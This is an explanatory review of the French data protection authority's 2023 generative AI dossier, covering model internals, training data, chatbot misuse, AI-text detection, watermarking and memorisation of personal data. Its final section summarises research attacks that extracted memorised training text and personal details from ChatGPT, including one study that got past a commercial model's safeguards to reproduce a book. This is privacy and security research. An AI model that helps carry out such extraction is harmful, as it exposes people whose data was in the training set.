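# LINC's generative AI dossier and its analyses of language models and privacy

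## What the dossier is and how it explains text and image generators

LINC's generative AI dossier is a series of four articles from spring 2023 on how systems such as ChatGPT work, which laws apply to them and what people do with them. LINC is the digital innovation laboratory of the CNIL (Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés), the French data protection authority. The CNIL oversees compliance in France with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, even if already public. Chatbots fall within the CNIL's remit because companies build them from huge amounts of web text, much of it about people, and because users type personal information into them.

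France created the CNIL in 1978. Its laboratory, LINC, followed in 2016, and a separate AI department in 2023 (Vallet, 2024, *Intelligence artificielle et protection des données*). The CNIL gives LINC two tasks: to think about new trends in digital technology, and to run experiments and build prototypes. The dossier includes some of both.

Part 1, *ChatGPT* (CNIL, 2025), explains the technology, drawing mostly on research papers by Google and OpenAI. Its English copy names no author. Part 2, *What regulations should govern the design of generative AI* (Malroux, 2025), is by a CNIL lawyer and applies copyright law and the GDPR to generative AI. Part 3, *From training to practice* (Biéri, 2025), is by a foresight officer and surveys uses and misuses, drawing largely on press reports. For part 4, *The laibours of Hercules* (Guillaumot and Pialat, 2023), a designer and an engineer at LINC tried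 out ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion between December 2022 and February 2023.

The CNIL's English listing gives 26 April 2023 as the date of all four parts, except for one of the three test articles, which is dated six days earlier. The April 26 date cannot be right for all of part 2, since Malroux reports a decision that the Italian data protection authority announced on 28 April. Either the article came out a few days late or someone updated it. The dossier was complete by 16 May, when the CNIL's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), an action plan, described all four parts. The English copies of parts 1 to 3 are dated 10 March 2025. LINC probably put a batch of translations online that month, since a CNIL listing from 2025 also dates the English version of a 2023 article on machine unlearning to the same week. The content is still from spring 2023, and Malroux treats the EU's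 AI Act as a draft.

### From words to vectors

Part 1 starts with how a model processes the prompt, the text that a user gives it. A program cannot calculate with words, so it replaces each one with a vector, a list of numbers. Training sets those numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists. Nobody decides what each position in the list stands for. In the CNIL article's example, "man" and "woman" may have close values in the fifth position, although no engineer reserved that position for "person".

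Once words are numbers, one can add and subtract them. In a toy case with two positions, one for royalty and one for being female, king is (1, 0), man is (0, 0) and woman is (0, 1). Then king − man + woman gives (1, 1), which is queen. With real vectors, the result is only close to queen. LINC shows the calculated vector beside the one for "queen", notes the remaining differences and asks whether bias could explain them. The example makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot pointed out in *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (2020) that the usual software excludes the three input words from the possible answers, and that without this rule the nearest word is often one of the three.

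LINC's main worry at this stage is that the model treats any association in its training texts as closeness in meaning. A model that learned "king" from Western history textbooks would place the word near different concepts than a model that learned it from Asian ones. This concern is sound and also applies to current models. LINC simplifies, however, by referring only to words. GPT models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network revises each token's initial vector in every layer.

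The article also wrongly gives 512 values as the length of the vectors in "Transformers, like the one used by ChatGPT". That is the length in the standard version of the translation model in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, a type of network. OpenAI has not published the figure for ChatGPT, but the eight GPT-3 models listed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which LINC itself cites, have vectors of 768 to 12,288 values.

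The slip matters because a model's size grows with the square of its vector length. A standard Transformer layer has about 12d² parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), where d is the vector length. The largest GPT-3 has 96 layers and a vector length of 12,288, so 12 × 96 × 12,288² gives about 174 billion parameters, close to the 175 billion that Brown and colleagues report. With d = 512, the same 96 layers would have about 300 million. LINC is right that longer vectors can carry more nuance and cost more to train, but the length it gives as a compromise is too small by a factor of 24.

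### Attention

A vector for an isolated word cannot show what "it" refers to. LINC illustrates this with two sentences from a 2017 Google blog post by Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the inventors of the Transformer: the animal did not cross the street because it was too tired, and the animal did not cross the street because it was too wide. "It" refers to the animal in the first sentence and the street in the second. A mechanism called attention links the pronoun to its noun. The CNIL article says attention compares every word with every other using a scalar product, which multiplies two vectors position by position and adds up the results. A high number means a strong link, and the network then builds a new vector for each word that takes its context into account.

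The article leaves out the formula, which Vaswani and colleagues give as

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

For every token, the network calculates three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The tables Q, K and V collect these vectors. The scalar product of one token's query with another token's key is a score. The network divides each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key vector, which is shorter than the token's full vector. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The token's new vector is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

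Suppose that "it" has a score of 3 with "animal" and 1 with "street", and that d = 2. Dividing by √2 gives 2.12 and 0.71. Raising e to these powers gives 8.34 and 2.03, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.80 and 0.20. The new vector for "it" is about four-fifths the value of "animal" plus one-fifth the value of "street". Without the division by √d, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. Vaswani and colleagues scale the scores down because, with long vectors, they can become so large that one weight is close to 1 and training stalls.

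LINC's explanation that attention measures closeness in meaning is also inconsistent with the formula. "It" and "animal" do not have similar meanings. The network compares a query with a key, and training shapes both, so a high score can reflect grammar, position or any other relation that helps with prediction. The network runs many such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads. LINC's figure of 12 to 96 heads for the versions of GPT-3 matches what Brown and colleagues report.

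Attention replaced the recurrent network, an older design that processes a text word by word. Recurrent networks have trouble learning from words far back, because the influence of those words on the corrections made during training shrinks exponentially with distance. If it halves with each word, less than a millionth is left after 20 words. LINC explains this well but wrongly equates the gradient with the error. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the error changes as the parameters change, and training uses it to adjust the parameters so that the error falls.

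### One token at a time

According to the CNIL article, GPT consists of an "encoder" that turns the prompt into vectors and a "decoder" that then generates the answer. That describes the translation model of 2017, where one network processed the English sentence and another produced the German translation. GPT has no separate encoder, and the same network handles the prompt and answer as a single sequence. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI called the first version, in 2018, a decoder-only Transformer, and GPT-3 kept that design.

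The animal example therefore works differently in GPT. In an encoder, each word can draw on the whole sentence, so "tired" can help determine what "it" refers to. In GPT, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so neither "tired" nor "wide" is available when the network processes "it". The link can form only when the network reaches that last word, which can draw on "it", "animal" and "street" together. Uszkoreit's pictures, which LINC reprints, show a translation system's encoder and could not come from ChatGPT.

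To generate text, the network gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-3, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks one token, adds it to the sequence and starts again. Chatbots normally pick tokens at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often, although LINC describes the program as always choosing the most likely word. In part 2, Malroux correctly warns that someone who asks ChatGPT about themselves may get a different answer each time because the model is probabilistic.

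### The training stages and their data

For a data protection authority, the most useful pages of part 1 are those on where the data comes from. Training starts with raw text. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the token that really followed becomes more probable. No one has to label anything, but the method requires enormous amounts of text. The CNIL article names the main sources of GPT-3: Common Crawl, which is a public archive of web pages, then WebText, Wikipedia and books. Brown and colleagues give the proportions:

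| Dataset | Tokens (billions) | Share of training text | Times the model went through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

The model was trained on less than half of the Common Crawl text but went through Wikipedia more than three times. Such repetition is relevant to memorisation, in which a model stores specific training examples in its parameters.

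Two of LINC's descriptions are inaccurate. It calls the books public-domain works, whereas Brown and colleagues say only that they come from "two internet-based books corpora". It also describes WebText as a collection that excludes Reddit posts with fewer than 3 "karmas", the points that Reddit users award each other. OpenAI did apply that threshold to posts, but it collected the web pages they linked to. WebText could therefore include information about people who had never used Reddit. LINC's doubt about the threshold is still justified, because three votes are weak evidence that a page is reliable.

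LINC also examined the 500 domains that Common Crawl harvested most. It found 79 ending in ".edu", the ending for accredited American institutions, but only one French university, ens-lyon.fr, and two French press sites, ouest-france.fr and lefigaro.fr. LINC concludes that a model repeating opinions from its data might not represent French society.

The conclusion is plausible, but the count is weak evidence for it. A list of the 500 largest sources leaves out the many smaller ones. It also describes the archive before OpenAI filtered it, which cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled higher-quality texts. Brown and colleagues provide stronger evidence for LINC's point, reporting that 93% of the words in GPT-3's training data were English and only 7% were in other languages, including French.

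A model that has only learned to continue text is a poor assistant. It may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. LINC bases its account of the next training stages on *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang et al., 2022), which describes InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT by the same methods, with small differences in how it collected data. It did not publish the figures for ChatGPT, so the ones LINC gives are those for InstructGPT.

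First, 40 annotators wrote example answers, and the network learned to imitate them. LINC's "around 11,000 examples" matches the 11,295 training prompts that the annotators wrote themselves. The annotators also answered 1,430 prompts from OpenAI's customers, which brings the total to nearly 13,000.

OpenAI then used human comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and the hired annotators ranked the answers. The CNIL article misreads this step, stating that OpenAI modified its API, the interface through which outside developers use its models, so that users could choose the best response. The difference matters for privacy because customers' own text went into the training data, though Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from each user and filtered the training prompts for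 personal information. The reward model learned the preferences of a few dozen contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

LINC's figure of "30,000 rated responses" is too low, because the paper counts prompts, of which there were about 33,000. An annotator ranked between four and nine answers for each prompt, which makes at least 130,000 rated answers. Four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so the reward model was trained on at least about 200,000 comparisons.

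In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from the version trained to imitate the annotators. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

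Data collection continues after launch. Citing ChatGPT's help pages, LINC notes that OpenAI reuses conversations to improve the service, reviewers may read them, and users can object. LINC also states, as an inference, that the conversations are probably used in further rounds of training.

Since 2023, developers have added a training stage that depends much less on human raters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. This training taught the model to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

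### Why the models produce falsehoods

None of these stages includes a check that each sentence is true. A hallucination is a false statement that a model generates because the words are a likely continuation of the text. The CNIL article attributes the problem to gaps in the training data. If the history of the French monarchy were missing, for example, the model would link "king" to more or less random notions and still produce an answer. LINC expects such errors to be hard to correct afterwards, and mentions an attempt by the technology writer Cobus Greyling to make ChatGPT reply that it did not know.

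A model can also get a fact wrong when that fact is in its training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) derive a lower bound on errors about arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If a fifth of these facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a model fresh from the first stage of training to get at least about a fifth of them wrong. They also blame the way developers test models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that abstains, as Greyling was asking it to, scores worse than one that guesses.

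### Image generators

The dossier says much less about how images are generated. Part 1 names Stable Diffusion as an image generator but doesn't explain how it works, even though it works quite differently from ChatGPT. Biéri treats such tools mainly as a source of fakes, and Guillaumot and Pialat use one without explaining it.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Its training takes a real image, spoils it with random noise, and has a network estimate what noise went in. Ho, Jain and Abbeel set out the standard recipe in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). If x₀ is the image and ε the noise, the spoiled image is

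x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

where a runs from nearly 1 (almost clean) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The network receives x and the noise level and estimates ε, and training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise.

A single pixel shows why this is useful. If its value is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and a = 0.25, the spoiled value is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866 × 0.4, or about 0.054. If a network estimated the noise correctly, the program could recover the original value by calculating (0.054 + 0.346) / 0.5 = 0.8. No network can do this in one step when the noise is heavy, because many different images could have produced the same noisy one. The program therefore generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, usually over a few dozen steps, with a new estimate at each.

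The network uses the text through attention. During training, it receives each noisy image with its caption, which another network has turned into vectors. The attention formula is the same as in a language model, with queries coming from the image and keys and values from the caption. The noise estimates therefore depend on the words, and at generation time the user's prompt replaces the caption. Many programs strengthen the prompt's effect by making one estimate with it and one without, then exaggerating the difference.

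In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2022), Rombach, Blattmann, Lorenz and colleagues reduced the computation enough for the process to run on an ordinary graphics card. They run it on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder then restores the full picture. The first public Stable Diffusion compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values each, from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

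The captioned images came from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion links to images on the web, each paired with the image's description from the page's code. Its makers extracted the links from Common Crawl, the archive that also supplied most of GPT-3's text. A photograph posted with a name in its description could therefore end up in an image generator's training data, just as a blog post could end up in a chatbot's.

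## LINC's tests of chatbots and the harms it saw in their use

Guillaumot and Pialat tried both kinds of generator informally in the winter of 2022–23, typing in requests and keeping the answers that amused or worried them. They describe no protocol or fixed set of prompts, and they rarely count anything. OpenAI also kept updating ChatGPT, so the versions of March 2023 already differed from the ones they had used. Such tests can show that a chatbot is capable of something, but they don't measure how often it happens.

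Guillaumot and Pialat also looked at how the interface encourages trust. OpenAI had presented an existing language model as a conversation, with answers appearing word by word. To them, this looked like a person weighing each word. But the pace doesn't indicate care, because the network does about as much calculation for a false word as for a true one.

### Cow eggs and missing libraries

For several weeks, LINC liked to demonstrate ChatGPT by asking it how to collect cow eggs. Guillaumot and Pialat report in *Caitch me if you can* (2023) that ChatGPT advised bringing a basket and a clean cloth and looking for nests in the pasture. Later, it replied that cows are mammals and don't lay eggs, no matter how they phrased the question or which language they used.

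That change is hard to interpret. ChatGPT may have become better at noticing false premises, or it may have learned the right answer to this one. A new false premise would be a better test. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of how models invent things when they write code, includes one. Seventeen models were asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a nonexistent package (ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry), and 16 went along with the request. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. This is a single striking example, so 16 out of 17 is not a general failure rate, but it does show that models still accepted a false premise after ChatGPT's answer about cow eggs had changed.

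LINC had seen the same problem with code. In Guillaumot and Pialat's *Is there a (co-)pilot in the plane?* (2023), ChatGPT writes a script that moves files with "secret" in their names to another folder and encrypts them. They found ChatGPT often accurate on short programs like this. They warned that, given longer or vaguer requests, it would probably suggest outdated methods or libraries that do not exist, and its code could lose data or open security holes. They advised checking everything before using it.

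Other researchers have since measured how often models invent packages. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), an earlier study of 16 models from 2024 found that 5.2% of the packages commercial models named were invented, compared with 21.7% for open models. For five leading models of 2026, the rates were 3.63% to 5.02%, about the level of the best commercial models two years before. At a rate of 4%, a program that uses ten packages has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one invented name, if the errors are independent (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34).

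Attackers can also register a malicious package under an invented name and wait for someone to install it. All five models had 104 invented names in common, which makes those names easier to predict. Registries had already removed malware published under at least 23 of the names the models suggested.

### What people type into chatbots

Guillaumot and Pialat warned that people who paste a program into ChatGPT to have it tidied, commented or translated could hand sensitive data to OpenAI. *Foray into the security toolbox of large language models* (Léautier, 2024), a later LINC article by an AI engineer, treats data in prompts as one of three main risks of chatbots. The company running the chatbot might use what people type for other purposes, and everyone who receives the data becomes responsible for keeping it secure. The other two risks are the reconstruction of training data and false or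 harmful output about a person.

LINC had no figures on how much people disclose. Two studies of chat logs from 2026 now provide some:

- *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found explicit personal health information in 21.31% of about 180,000 ChatGPT conversations. In 632 of them, users had typed in direct clinical identifiers such as patient numbers.
- *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found personal information of some kind in 34.5% of about 1.2 million messages. Users seldom stated their age (1.5%) or gender (0.3%) outright. They mostly revealed who they were through the details of what they wanted help with.

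The percentages are not comparable, because one study counts conversations and the other counts single messages. Both rely on automatic classifiers, which make mistakes, but disclosure would still be routine even if the classifiers were wrong half the time.

A small experiment in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) suggests why. Ten people did tasks that involved sensitive material. With a plain chatbot, eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy and shared most of the sensitive details. Of the other two, one sometimes held details back and one barely used the chatbot. When the researchers added a panel that flagged sensitive details, participants generally anonymised what it flagged but made little effort to protect what it missed. Ten people are too few to estimate how common these behaviours are, but the result supports LINC's view that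 interface design affects what people disclose.

### Amelia

For their image test, Guillaumot and Pialat asked ChatGPT to invent a character. It described Amelia, a 25-year-old plant scientist with dark brown hair and green eyes, and they turned the description into prompts for Stable Diffusion. They explain in *Lock, Stock and Two Smoking BAIrrels* (2023) that the difficulty was getting the same woman twice. The program also produced extra limbs, blurred eyes and backgrounds that made no sense. They sorted the pictures by eye, fed some back into the program, and got 17 usable images out of more than 300.

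They then placed Amelia in scenes that would ruin a real person's reputation. She appeared as a drug user, an arms trafficker and the victim of leaked pornographic pictures. Many of these attempts failed in odd ways. For example, some guns came out as cameras. They also gave Amelia an Instagram account, with captions by ChatGPT.

The ratio of 17 to 300, one of the few numbers in the tests, reflects the judgement of two people and the software of early 2023. It also comes from an unusually hard task, since Amelia was invented and had no photographs to start from. Guillaumot and Pialat remark that the process is faster with existing content or a celebrity's name, so even then a real person with pictures online was an easier target than Amelia.

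### Reported misuse

Biéri collected press reports of real-world misuse, some of it fraud. A chatbot can write a convincing message in the style of a bank or the tax authorities, and criminals had already set up a fake ChatGPT site that installed malware. Families had received calls that used a clone of a relative's voice to ask urgently for money. A journalist had used an artificial voice to get into a bank account. Biéri also reports that people were using image generators to make pornographic pictures of women without their consent.

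Other problems arise without bad intentions. The news site CNET published financial articles with arithmetic mistakes made by a text generator. ChatGPT gave answers without sources, or with invented ones, so readers could not check them. Biéri contrasts this with a search engine, which at least lets people compare several pages.

These reports establish that each kind of harm had occurred or was feasible. But Biéri's main claim is that generative AI makes such abuse possible on an industrial scale, though he accepts that deepfakes are not new and dates the first successful voice scams to 2019. Anecdotes are poor evidence for this claim because it is about quantity. The journalist's experiment shows that a bank's voice check can fail, but not how many thieves have got past one. Biéri gives no count of victims or losses for phishing, voice fraud or sexual deepfakes, and no rate for invented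 sources. The closest measurement is for software packages, where a program can check whether a name exists. Phishing is much harder to count because a victim usually can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

### False accusations

Léautier's example of a harmful output is the case of Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter. Bernklau typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see how the chatbot would describe his articles. It described him as an escaped psychiatric patient, a convicted child abuser and a conman who preyed on the bereaved. Futurism, citing the German broadcaster SWR, reports that Copilot also gave his address, his telephone number and a route to his home. Because these details were correct, they made the false accusations more dangerous.

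Léautier cites an article by the computing lecturer Simon Thorne, which Nieman Lab also published as *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). Thorne infers that Bernklau's name appeared beside accounts of crimes in the training data, so the words most strongly associated with him were those of the trials he had covered. This fits the way language models work, but Thorne did not test it. Microsoft responded by giving Copilot a prepared answer about Bernklau, which explains the error and says he is not guilty. This protects only Bernklau, so another court reporter would have to discover the problem and complain separately.

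The French member of parliament Éric Bothorel had already made a similar complaint in April 2023, that ChatGPT gave out incorrect information about him, in breach of the GDPR. Known cases are a poor guide to how common the problem is, because only the person who asks sees a chatbot's answer, and most people will never learn what answers others have received about them.

### Detection after the fact

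Biéri considers two technical remedies, both meant to reveal that a machine produced the content. They would help with a faked photograph or recording but would do little for Bernklau, who already knew he was reading a chatbot's answer.

One remedy is detection after the fact, in which a program learns to tell human from machine text by its style. Biéri's example is a detector that OpenAI released in January 2023. It caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Suppose that a teacher runs it on 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100:

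| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| Written by a person | 81 | 819 | 900 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Only 26 of the 107 flags are correct, so about three out of four accused students are innocent. The lack of a flag is also weak evidence that a student didn't use AI, since AI wrote 8.3% of the unflagged essays, compared with 10% of all the essays. If AI had written half of all the essays, 130 flags would be correct and 45 wrong. Interpreting a flag therefore requires some idea of how common AI writing is in the group.

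OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports the two rates for a "challenge set" of English texts, so results in ordinary use could differ. OpenAI warned that the tool was very unreliable below 1,000 characters and should not be the main basis for a decision. It withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy. The English version of Biéri's article, dated 2025, still presents it as available from OpenAI.

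LINC returned to the subject that October with *Overview and out perspective for artificial content detection solutions* (Léautier, 2023), which cites a test of about twenty detectors by Pegoraro and colleagues. Even the best detector caught only about half of the AI texts. Léautier also cites press reports that detectors more often flag the work of people writing in a foreign language as AI-generated, a danger Biéri had foreseen in the spring.

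False accusations have since become much rarer, at least with the best tools. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram, a commercial detector, on 5,000 scientific abstracts written by people. Pangram flagged one (0.02%). At that rate, the teacher with 900 human essays would expect to accuse nobody, and even at the top of the confidence interval (0.11%) only about one student. General-purpose models can now do this work too. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that their false-positive rates are near zero and that the model Sol costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. Those rates are for English documents, so they can't be used to answer Biéri's question about other languages.

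*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled these essays as AI. GPTZero's rate of false flags rose about tenfold when the researchers broadened the definition of a flag to include the label "mixed" and less confident verdicts.

A flag from a good detector is now fairly strong evidence of AI use, but detectors still miss a lot of AI text, so the lack of a flag proves very little. The number of AI-rewritten abstracts that Pangram missed depended strongly on which version of a language model had rewritten them, which supports Biéri's prediction that detectors would have to keep up with every new model. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram's high scores for AI text largely disappeared after software reworded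 the text to sound human.

### Watermarks

The other remedy is for the AI company to mark its output. For text, Biéri goes too far in writing that a watermark shows "with certainty" that a machine generated the content. *Digital watermark* (Léautier, 2023) describes a method by Kirchenbauer and colleagues that produces only a probability. Before each new token, the program uses the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and the rest, and makes the green tokens somewhat more likely to be chosen. Readers don't notice the change, but someone who can reconstruct the lists can count the green tokens.

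If half the vocabulary is green each time, an unmarked text of T tokens should contain about T/2 green ones. With G green tokens, the test calculates

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

which is the surplus in standard deviations. Suppose that 70% of the tokens are green. In a text of 200 tokens, that makes 140 instead of 100, and z is about 5.7. Chance would produce such a surplus less than once in 100 million texts. In a text of 20 tokens, the same share makes 14 instead of 10, which happens by chance about 6% of the time. Hence Léautier's warning that the method is weak on short texts, and also on texts that someone has edited.

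Léautier called watermarking the most robust way to detect artificial content, but thought it immature for text. He also saw a use for it in data protection, since social networks that marked their users' data might later be able to prove that someone had harvested it to train a model. His main objection is that every method needs the system's maker to cooperate, so it fails when the maker is malicious.

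The law has since made cooperation compulsory for companies in the EU market. According to *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025), the idea of marking AI text first appeared in a 2023 opinion of the French digital ethics committee. The European Commission explains that the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Those who publish deepfakes must label them. The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. By then, about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, had signed a code of practice on how to comply. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking, according to Ball's *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026).

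Watermarking still has its old technical limits. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the code's drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens for text because marking can harm the quality of very short passages. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a method related to the green-list method, in which a secret key and the preceding words determine choices that the model would otherwise make at random. The watermark contains nothing that identifies the user. It is sparse in code and factual passages, where few alternative words would work equally well, and a complete rewrite removes it. A positive result means that Claude probably helped produce the text, perhaps only by editing it. A negative result does not show that a person wrote the text, since it could have come from another company's model, which would use a different key.

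*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), a study for the European Commission, lists logging among the alternatives. In the simplest form of logging, the provider keeps copies of everything its system writes and compares suspect texts with them. This might make reworded text easier to spot, but the provider would have to store a great many private conversations.

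## How much personal data models memorise and can reveal

A chatbot can also expose people who have never used one, if it was trained on their data. LINC wrote about such leaks before ChatGPT was released, in its April 2022 dossier *Sécurité des systèmes d'IA*, which sorts attacks on AI systems by their aim. Manipulation misleads a working system, for example with a doctored image. Infection corrupts the training data or the model. Exfiltration steals information, so it matters most for privacy. The dossier cites a survey in which 25 of 28 organisations did not know how to secure their AI systems. It also reports that experts still considered the attacks fairly theoretical and hard to carry out.

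The generative AI dossier of 2023 only mentioned that someone might retrieve training data. LINC returned to the problem on 26 May 2023, when it published *Understand machine unlearning: anatomy of a goldfish*, which discusses removing data from a model after training. Léautier listed three risks of chatbots in October 2024, including the reconstruction of training data. This risk is the hardest of the three for the people affected to notice, because they may not know that the training data included them.

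### What counts as memorisation

Most experiments use a definition like the one in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), by Carlini, Ippolito, Jagielski and colleagues. A passage is memorised if the model, given the text that came before it in a training document, reproduces it exactly. In a typical test, the prompt and the passage are 50 tokens each, and the model always outputs the most likely next token.

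This test can miss memorised text, because a chatbot chooses tokens at random and can occasionally produce a passage that is never the likeliest continuation. If the passage has a probability p of appearing in one attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.5%, 200 attempts give a chance of about 63%. The test can also count text as memorised when the model could have predicted it, such as the continuation of a list of numbers. A random ten-digit telephone number is much better evidence of memorisation, since a guess would have a one in ten billion chance of being right.

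Regurgitation is the output of memorised text, intended or not. Extraction is the deliberate recovery of such text. A membership inference attack aims only to determine whether a given record was in the training data, but even that can be sensitive. LINC's example in 2022 was a model that sets the difficulty of a game for people with Alzheimer's disease. Anyone who learns that a person's record helped train it also learns the diagnosis. These attacks work because models tend to make more confident predictions on data they were trained on. The attacker often trains substitute models on known data to learn how to recognise that difference.

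Model inversion reconstructs an approximation of the training data from a model's outputs or parameters. Fredrikson and colleagues, whose work LINC cites, recovered blurred but recognisable faces from a facial recognition system in 2015. LINC's dossier uses "model inversion" and "data extraction" as synonyms, but they differ. Inversion typically produces an average picture of a category, which identifies someone when the category is a single person. Extraction from a language model can produce someone's exact address.

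### The experiments up to 2023

The 2022 dossier gives the impression that researchers extracted credit card and social security numbers from a model like GPT-3. The experiment it cites, from *The Secret Sharer* (2019) by Carlini, Liu, Erlingsson and colleagues, used a much smaller recurrent network trained on emails from the energy company Enron.

Léautier cites a better example, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), by Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues. They had GPT-2 write 600,000 texts, used statistical signs of memorisation to pick 1,800 candidates, and confirmed that 604 contained memorised training text. Of the 604, 46 named individuals outside news stories and another 32 included contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses.

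The success rate of 604 in 1,800 measures how well the selection method worked, not how often GPT-2 leaks training data. LINC reports an estimate by Wallace and colleagues that at least 0.1% of the texts GPT-2 generated contained long passages copied from its training data. At that rate, a service generating ten million texts a day would produce 10,000 with copied passages, though many would be harmless material such as software licences.

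*Quantifying Memorization* explains what makes models more likely to copy training data. Carlini and colleagues used GPT-Neo, a family of models whose training data is public, so they could test passages from it directly. Larger models memorised more, and each tenfold increase in parameters raised memorisation by about 19 percentage points. Passages were also easier to recover when they occurred more often in the training data or when the prompt was longer. The largest model, with six billion parameters, reproduced 33% of the tested passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

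Those percentages come from a sample chosen to include many repeated passages. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the model had memorised at least 1% of its full 825-gigabyte training dataset, which is still a lot of text.

Image generators also memorise some of their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues took the captions of 350,000 of the most repeated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each. Among these 175 million pictures, an automatic comparison found near-copies of 94 training images, including photographs of identifiable people. That is about one in 3,700 of the images tested. Repeated images are the most likely to be memorised, so the rate for a photograph that appeared online once should be far lower.

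In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues found an unusual kind of request that made ChatGPT output training text about 150 times as often. ChatGPT had seemed safer than GPT-2 because its later training had taught it to answer as an assistant instead of continuing web text, but these requests made it drop that behaviour. With $200 of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, which they confirmed by searching nine terabytes of web text. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised identifying details.

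Extracting memorised passages cost about two cents each, so it was no longer the theoretical threat described in LINC's 2022 dossier. The extraction also showed that training a chatbot to behave well can hide memorised data without removing it.

### Measurements on newer models

Later models can store much longer texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), by Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues, measures the probability that a model will reproduce each 50-token excerpt of a book. Llama 3.1 70B would do so at least half the time for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 4.4% for a Llama model of similar size from 2023.

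Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues then tested four commercial models from 2025 in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). Without the researchers bypassing any safeguards, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the same book nearly word for word and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after they bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4%. The results show that a commercial chatbot can contain almost an entire book, but they can't be used to rank the models because the set-up differed between them.

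Famous novels are the easiest texts for a model to memorise because the web is full of copies and quotations. Most private individuals' details appear far less often. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found lower rates of memorisation than in earlier Gemma models, and an automatic detector found no personal information in the memorised outputs. Google DeepMind was testing its own models, and it used ordinary prompts from the training data rather than a determined attack. Still, the results suggest that copying private details can be rare even in a model that has memorised some text.

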